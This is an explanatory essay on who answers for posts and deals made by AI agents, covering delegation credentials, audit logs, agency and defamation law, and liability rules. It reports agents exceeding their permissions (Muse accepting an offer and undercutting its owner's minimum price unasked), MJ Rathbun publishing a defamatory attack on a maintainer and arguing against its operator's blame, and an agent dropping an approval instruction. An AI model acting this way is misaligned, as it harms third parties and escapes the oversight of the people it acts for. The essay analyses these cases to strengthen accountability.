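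### Identity fixed in advance

Tracing a post would be easier if the agent identified itself before posting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* describes how to do this by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user signs in with an identity provider and registers her agent there. She then issues a signed *delegation token*, which refers to one token identifying her and another identifying the agent. The delegation token can also specify limits on the task, an expiry time, a way to revoke it, and an address where services can log the agent's actions.

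A platform that receives the token can check that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has granted the permissions the agent claims. Nobody has to plant anything or search other customers' sessions afterwards. The public doesn't need to see the user's name either, because a related kind of credential can reveal only the facts a service needs.

Delegation credentials work only if the operator takes part. Someone who wants to harass a stranger can leave the token out and have the agent sign in as a person, unless the platform requires proof of who is behind each account. The credentials are therefore most useful to an honest principal and the people she deals with, while canaries are for tracing operators who never identified themselves.

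A token that allows posting also doesn't prove that the user agreed to a particular post. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a payment system that ties approval to a specific transaction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's signed authorization includes a *hash* of the transaction, a short code computed from its contents that changes if they change. An approval for one payment therefore isn't valid for another, and the system returns a receipt. A later proposal makes each authorization usable only once.

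The same method would work for posts. The potter would sign a hash of the text she had read, and her software would publish only text matching that hash, and only once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers one system that already ties signed credentials to specific calls, and others in which an intermediary holds the account's credentials and carries out only the operations the user has granted. That intermediary would be a good place to keep the log.

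### Logs that show what the principal authorized

An outsider has to infer what a person told her agent, but the principal can simply keep a record of it. The record has to cover more than the post:

| Log entry | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The principal's instruction, word for word, with its time | What she asked for |
| The personality file, saved notes and standing rules as they were at that time | Other instructions that influenced the agent |
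| Permission settings and token scopes, with the dates she granted and withdrew them | What the agent could do, and whether an "always allow" applied |
| The agent, operator, social account, vendor and model version | Which system acted, and for whom |
| The messages, pages and tool results the agent read | Whether it followed a planted instruction or misread an ordinary one |
| The tool call, with the exact text and destination | What the agent tried to publish |
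| Each approval or refusal, with the person, the time and the text shown | Whether anyone agreed to this post |
| The platform's response, with the post's address and time | What appeared, and when |

If no person approved the post, the log should record the rule that let it through. Permission settings alone don't show what the operator intended. Robb's "always allow" setting explains how Muse could accept an offer without asking, but only his instructions could show whether he wanted it to.

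It is easy to forget to keep old versions of the personality file. Shambaugh asked to see the history of MJ Rathbun's file because it could have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote "Don't stand down", and when. An ordinary version-control system saves each change with its date and the account that made it, so it would record this automatically if the agent and the operator used different accounts.

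Software outside the agent should write the log, and the agent should not have permission to change it. Other people may still doubt the log if the principal controls it, because she could have edited it after the trouble began. They have more reason to trust it if its times and texts match the platform's and the vendor's records, which she can't alter. She could also send a hash of each day's log to someone else, who could later use it to confirm that the log hadn't changed, without needing to read the log.

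The log will contain what buyers and friends wrote to the potter, so it needs protection and a deletion date. She might keep it for a few months after the kiln sells, in case the buyer disputes what her agent told him about the voltage. A complete log can also be used against her, for instance if it shows that she approved the wrong voltage herself.

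## Who answers for what the agent posted

A complete log can show how a wrong post came about, but it doesn't settle who must honour any promise in the post or pay for any harm it caused. Promises fall mainly under agency law, the rules on when one person can commit another to a deal. Harm to outsiders, such as harm from a false accusation, falls under tort law, which covers civil wrongs. Judges developed both with people in mind, and how these laws apply to software is unsettled. Most legal writing on AI agents concerns the United States, so its conclusions may not hold elsewhere.

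### Agency law and the accepted offer

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) sums up American case law. An agent's promise can bind the principal if she authorised it (*actual authority*), led the other side to think she had (*apparent authority*), or accepted it afterwards (*ratification*). Courts in Canada, where Robb listed his keyboard, use much the same ideas. Some lawyers call apparent authority "ostensible authority", as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) does.

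*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that actual authority extends beyond the principal's exact words to whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the principal to want. In its example, an agent has something urgent to send, no directions on how to send it, and easy access to FedEx. The agent probably has implied authority to choose the expensive service. That authority depends on what the agent could reasonably conclude from the principal's words and conduct, even if the principal privately wanted something else.

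Muse has no understanding in the legal sense, so it helps to imagine a human assistant in its place. Robb tells her to answer his buyers without checking each message, and he gives her the pickup address. She might well think she could accept a decent offer. He expects her to ask first but never tells her so. On the other listing, where Muse seemingly offered to take $100 less than Robb's stated minimum, no assistant could reasonably have thought she had permission. Robb can therefore argue that he authorised neither the keyboard deal nor the discount, but his argument is much stronger for the discount.

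Meta's later description of the product, *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026), gives him some support. It promises that "Each yes covers only what you approved" and that purchases need approval every time. It doesn't promise the latter for sales, although accepting an offer commits a user just as much as making one.

Apparent authority protects the outsider when he reasonably believes the agent has authority and his belief comes from something the principal said or did. Limits the principal keeps to herself don't count against him. A buyer who accepted the $100 discount in good faith might therefore be able to hold Robb to it, even though Robb had ruled it out.

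Usman thought he was dealing with Robb the whole time, so he had no belief about an agent's authority. A court might reach the same result more simply by treating the messages that Robb had set his account to send as Robb's own. It could also apply *estoppel*, under which someone who carelessly lets another person believe in a deal may have to cover what that person loses by relying on it. Usman's loss would be the wasted drive.

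Robb has suggested that Meta label automatic replies "Sent By Muse", according to SMARTmania. A buyer who saw the label could ask whether the agent was allowed to accept offers, and a seller could more easily refuse a bargain that the buyer had reason to doubt.

A principal ratifies an unauthorised act when she later agrees to be bound by it, or behaves as though she has agreed, while knowing the important facts. The apology that Muse sent from Robb's account can't have ratified anything, because Robb didn't know about the deal and an agent can't approve its own unauthorised act. NDTV Profit reports that Muse then offered to try to complete the sale on another day. If Robb had agreed, he would have ratified the deal. Instead, in the first message he wrote to Usman himself, about 24 hours later, he complained that Muse "literally took control" of his Marketplace account, which is a fairly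 clear refusal. A principal who learns of an unwanted deal and keeps quiet while the buyer sets out is in a weaker position.

Nobody is likely to sue over a CA$15 keyboard, but the same thing can happen with larger sums. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

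Yao argues that a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment, which seems right for actual authority. Apparent authority would depend on what Heyneman had done to make the agent look entitled to spend his money. The organisers didn't need to argue either kind of authority, because they controlled who got in.

### Where the comparison with human agents fails

According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program can't be a legal agent, although some scholars whom Kolt discusses in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) disagree. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites the lack of consent, since software can't agree to act under anyone's control.

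According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape a deal usually argue either that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. The first argument is easy to make about software, but winning it may not help the principal. If the program isn't an agent, it is a tool, and a person who uses a tool to send a message is still the sender.

Electronic commerce law supports the same conclusion. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted. Under that act, a program can form a contract with a person even if nobody reviewed what the program did. Ontario has a similar statute. The ordinary rules on mistakes still apply, so a buyer who notices that an agent has dropped a zero from the price may be unable to hold the seller to the lower price.

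Human and AI agents differ more when they disobey. A human agent who claims authority she doesn't have is usually personally liable to the person she dealt with. Muse has no money and nobody can sue it, so the buyer, the seller or Meta has to bear the loss.

It isn't obvious who the principal is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the scholarship, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to identify the principal by her involvement, her power to supervise and her ability to control the agent directly. These criteria point partly to Robb, who chose the task and could disconnect Muse, and partly to Meta, which runs Muse, designed its permission screens and can change how it behaves. The survey also criticises this literature for relying on the common law and neglecting other traditions, such as civil law.

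### An accusation that nobody read

Shambaugh had no deal with MJ Rathbun or its operator, so agency law on contracts would help him little. His natural claim would be defamation. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about him, that the statement was the kind that damages a reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. He may also have to prove the harm it caused.

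Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but parts of it would be hard to sue over. Calling someone an insecure elitist is probably opinion. An invented account of why he rejected the code could be defamatory if readers would take it as fact and think less of him for it. An obvious but trivial error about the software wouldn't be enough.

In defamation law, *publication* means intentionally or negligently communicating a statement to at least one person other than its target. An operator may count as having published a post he never read, because he set up the blog, gave the agent the credential and told it to write. He may also be responsible for leaving the post up. American law can hold a person liable for defamatory material on property he controls if he knows about it and unreasonably fails to remove it. Courts would have to decide how far that rule extends to a blog, but an operator who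 has heard that a post attacks someone and can delete it would be unwise to leave it up.

The degree of fault a target must prove depends on whether the target is a private person or a public figure. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, that the operator took less care than a reasonable person would have. A public figure has to show that the operator knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never reads the agent's posts has no doubts about any particular sentence, so not reading them may protect him against a senator's claim but not a neighbour's. This protection is limited, because courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as recklessness, and the operator knows about the post once the target complains. The maintainer of a widely used library might count as a public figure in disputes about that library and as a private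 person in other disputes.

If negligence is enough to make someone responsible, Rathbun's operator should arguably have read each post before it went out, which would have taken a few minutes. In his favour, the personality file told the agent not to be an asshole, and few people in February 2026 would have expected a rejected pull request to lead to a personal attack. But he had also asked for strong opinions and regular blogging, told the agent to answer people without consulting him, and let it publish without review.

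The operator could say that he didn't foresee this particular attack. Lior, whom Yao cites, suggests that courts can consider whether it was foreseeable that agents would sometimes fail in this sort of way, even if nobody predicted the specific failure. That argument has become stronger since the attack, because anyone who now gives a similar agent a blog can read about what happened.

In England and Canada, a defamation claimant doesn't generally have to prove negligence, so an operator there could be worse off, though he may have other defences. The hosting platform is often better protected. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what other people post, but it is less clear that this covers text a company's own model has written. That could matter a good deal on Facebook Marketplace, where Meta supplies both the platform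 and Muse.

### One attack in three stages

Negligence explains when an operator may be liable but not how to divide the blame between him and the people who built the software. Yao proposes to do this by examining each harmful step separately. The method relies on the agent's log and distinguishes three relationships between a person and an AI system:

- In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step, and ordinary rules on defective products apply.
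- In *collaborative planning*, one side sets the plan and the other carries it out. When a person sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a builder doesn't usually answer for the builder's careless methods.
- In *autonomous drift*, the agent pursues something that the person never asked for. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic". If a delivery driver abandons his round to visit a friend and hits a cyclist on the way, his employer may not be liable.

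Yao applies this to the matplotlib case under the name "reputational attack agent". The operator first authorised a lawful objective: find bugs, submit fixes, respond to activity on GitHub and blog about the work. This stage was collaborative planning. The agent then allegedly turned criticism of its code into an attack on the critic. Yao regards this as a shift towards drift, because no specific instruction or reviewed facts supported the attack. Finally, the agent published the attack without anyone's confirmation, and at that point the main issue is why the system allowed it to publish.

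The middle stage is the hardest to classify. Yao's test is whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects the operator's objective to the harmful step. Shambaugh believes the agent attacked him to shame him into accepting the code. If the log shows that it did, the attack was a terrible way of pursuing the assigned goal, and the contractor comparison applies. If the log shows no such connection, the agent had drifted. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have only the published posts.

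Both comparisons tend to move liability away from the person who gave the instruction. A careless human contractor can pay for his own mistakes, but software can't, so Yao would often put that share on the developer or the *deployer*, the person or company that put the agent into service. In this case, however, Yao makes the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may still bear primary liability if the system lacked suitable permissions and checks.

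This works better for Muse than for MJ Rathbun. Meta decides what its permission buttons cover, and ordinary users can't change them. Rathbun's operator installed OpenClaw himself, connected the accounts and told the agent not to ask him. He was arguably the deployer as well as the user, in which case he should still be responsible under the framework. He also switched between vendors, which makes it harder to blame any one of them for failing to notice what the agent was doing.

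The frolic comparison also has a weakness. A driver who visits a friend is acting for himself, but an agent has no private life, so if it does something strange while running on the operator's instructions and credentials, it is less obvious that the operator's responsibility should end. Yao presents the framework as a proposal that still needs testing against court decisions, so a principal shouldn't use it to predict how a judge would rule.

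### How permissions and approval gates shift the blame

Yao would judge a developer partly by the safeguards in the product. The agent should describe an action and get confirmation before taking it if the action is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious legal or financial consequences. It should also check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal, show how certain it is of claims that people may rely on, and keep a record that nobody can alter without detection.

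| What the software offers | What the operator does | Where the blame tends to go |
|---|---|---|
| No way to hold a post for approval | Connects it to an account anyway | Towards the developer, with a share for the operator |
| An approval gate and a vague "always allow" button | Presses the button | Shared, with more for the developer the vaguer the wording |
| A gate and a specific warning that the agent may accept offers | Turns the gate off | Mostly towards the operator |
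| A gate that stays on for serious actions | Modifies the software to avoid it | Almost entirely towards the operator |
| A gate showing the exact text and its context | Approves a false accusation | Towards whoever approved it |

An operator who chooses an autonomous mode takes on more of the blame, provided he received a specific warning and understood it. But Yao doesn't think that permission to "send replies autonomously" can excuse a design that lets an agent invent damaging allegations about a third party. This seems fair for someone using a phone app, who can't be expected to imagine every kind of message. It is harder to defend for a programmer who removes the checks on purpose.

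Robb's permission belongs in the second row of the table. He says Meta promised a clearer explanation, which isn't an admission of fault. Still, he would have had much less to complain about if a warning had mentioned offers and addresses.

Meta also has a good reason for not asking users to approve everything. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that, according to executives, people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which can make the product less safe. Evidence on approval fatigue supports them. This justifies letting the agent send "Yep still available!" without asking, but not letting it agree to a deal and invite the buyer round.

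What a developer knew also matters. In November 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, based on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee received bank balances that he feared were another user's. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and attributed many of the apparent mix-ups to the model making things up. The posts can't show what Meta knew when Robb pressed the button in September, the month Muse launched. But if a similar harm occurs next year, Meta will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it.

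The party with the best evidence often has the most to lose from it. Yao therefore suggests that if a developer or deployer controlled a log that is missing or incomplete, a court could assume the missing part was unfavourable to that party, or make that party prove its case. The same reasoning could also apply to an operator who deletes an agent's history after a complaint.

### The defence that the AI did it

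In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The wording covers Meta as a developer, someone who edits an OpenClaw personality file, and a person who uses AI to sell a keyboard.

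In a California lawsuit, Rathbun's operator couldn't argue that the agent acted on its own. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so Shambaugh would still have to prove every part of a defamation claim. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defendants can offer evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that other people share the fault. The operator could therefore argue that he had no reason to expect what the agent did, which may be much the same defense in a form the statute allows.

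*AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The bill itself leaves that problem to the courts.

Before agents were common, a Canadian tribunal held a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline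 to pay Moffatt about C$800, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

In both Moffatt's case and the keyboard sale, a person relied on what software wrote through an official channel. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also ran its own customer service, and the chatbot only gave information. A private seller using another company's agent could argue that he had less control over it. But he would struggle to argue that the buyer should have known this, because the buyer saw only the seller's name.

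The European Union has made it easier to sue developers, though mostly for harms other than those caused by wrong posts. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defect can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The harm must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property or loss of private data. Financial loss or a breach of privacy doesn't qualify by itself, and the directive doesn't list damage to reputation.

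The directive would therefore not cover Usman's wasted evening, or Shambaugh's damaged reputation unless he could show a psychological injury. It would be more likely to cover an agent destroying someone's family photographs. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the developers of programs like OpenClaw.

### MJ Rathbun's objection

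The agent has published an argument against blaming its operator. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh reproduces on The Shamblog, it wrote that "the operator is responsible" confuses running an autonomous agent with managing a person. A boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, it argued, but an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. The agent also pointed out that its operator only advised it to stop arguing with maintainers after the matplotlib incident.

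Shambaugh finds the comment confused and gives it little weight. A language model can argue fluently for almost any position, and the operator, who would benefit from this argument, may have asked for it. Still, other people might make the same argument, so it deserves an answer.

It is right about instructions. Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction to wait for approval, and the rule in Rathbun's file didn't prevent the attack. If written instructions were the operator's only means of control, it would be somewhat unfair to blame him for a failure, because he couldn't reliably have prevented it.

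An operator can read an agent's posts before they go out, revoke its credential, delete its blog, change its model or switch it off. An employer can't do most of these things to an employee, and dismissing a person usually takes longer than closing a program. An operator who can't reliably correct an agent has more reason to limit its tools before it starts.

The point about timing also counts against the operator. A boss who urges restraint beforehand has at least tried to prevent the harm, so most people would hold him less responsible than one who objects only afterwards. The agent claims the opposite, that the boss who objects only afterwards "bears less responsibility." Either way, the operator's responsibility doesn't depend on whether an agent resembles an employee, because he himself chose to give software a public blog and not to read what it published.

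### A reporter who took the blame

Ars Technica's retracted article is a useful comparison because its invented quotations also came from AI. According to The Shamblog, the publication admitted this in a statement, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Neither the publication nor the reporter blamed the software.

The correction wasn't perfect. Ars Technica had removed the article with a note that it "did not meet our standards", and Shambaugh worried that readers would conclude that the wider story about the agent was false. He asked the publication to restore the text and explain exactly what was wrong. He could make that request because he knew who was responsible for the article. Angry readers knew too, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under the statement.

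Shambaugh considers this an example of the system working, and he has a point. The reporter had a career to protect and the publication had readers to keep, so both had reasons to correct the record and take more care next time. Rathbun's anonymous operator faced no such pressure. A newspaper editor accepts that her paper has to correct an invented quotation even if she didn't invent it herself. People who let agents post in their names could reasonably correct their agents' errors in the same way, whatever a court might decide about their share of the fault.

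### Who should answer

The case for holding the principal responsible is that an outsider such as Usman relied on her name, can usually find her, and had no part in choosing the agent. She also benefits when the agent works. It would be unfair to make Usman study Meta's permission screens before he could complain. The objection is that a principal may have taken reasonable care and relied on a vendor's promise that the product would ask before doing anything important.

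Where the operator is someone else, he is the most likely to be at fault for a bad set-up, because he chose the tools, wrote the instructions and decided what to review. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports that regulators tend to hold the deployer responsible, not the company that supplies the model. Its interviews with ten practitioners also show that a large organisation may have thousands of agents and struggle to oversee each one. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for this problem, but the problem is real. It is also partly the organisation's own fault, because it chose to run agents it can't supervise.

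Platforms have an interest in putting responsibility on users. Moltbook's terms once described agents as responsible for what they posted, which in practice left nobody responsible. Within days of Meta's purchase of the site in March 2026, the terms made users "solely responsible", according to AI News' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* adds that this applies whether the agents act "autonomously or otherwise". The clause may help Meta in a dispute with a user, but a stranger defamed by an agent never agreed to it.

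Only developers can fix an unsafe default for everybody. Thousands of sellers pressing the same unclear button will make the same mistake, and changing the button is more efficient than educating the sellers. Ordinary negligence and product liability rules can apply to builders whose designs make theft possible, although *Surprise The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, published by Tech Policy Press, complains that no liability rules do. Those rules may be slow and expensive to use, however, and Europe's new ones leave out much of the harm that posts do. The case for blaming developers is weakest when an operator has ignored a clear warning or removed a safeguard.

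Dividing liability between the operator and the developer can leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose an attack does $10,000 of harm, and a court finds the operator 70% at fault and the developer 30%. If each has to pay only its own share and nobody can find the operator, the victim collects $3,000. If the law lets the victim recover everything from either of them, the victim can collect the full $10,000 from the developer, which then has to look for the operator to recover the operator's share. A developer would reasonably object to paying for harm that was mostly a stranger's fault, especially if it gave its software away.

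When an agent posts from a named account, it is probably fairest for the account holder to deal first with anyone the post harmed, then recover what she can from the operator or the vendor. She should correct the post and compensate them for any reasonable loss without waiting for experts to work out why the model did it. The vendor should still bear some responsibility, and more if its permissions were misleading or its product offered no practical way to review a serious action. This arrangement fails when the agent has its own account and an anonymous operator, because the person harmed has nobody to approach.

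A restaurant that hires a marketing firm can settle much of this in the contract, which should specify who pays when an agent promises a refund or insults a customer, who can approve posts, and who must keep the logs. The restaurant should also ask whether the firm's insurance covers posts that no employee wrote. Yao notes that insurers have begun to offer AI liability cover to small businesses. Some firms may start using approval gates because insurers ask about them.
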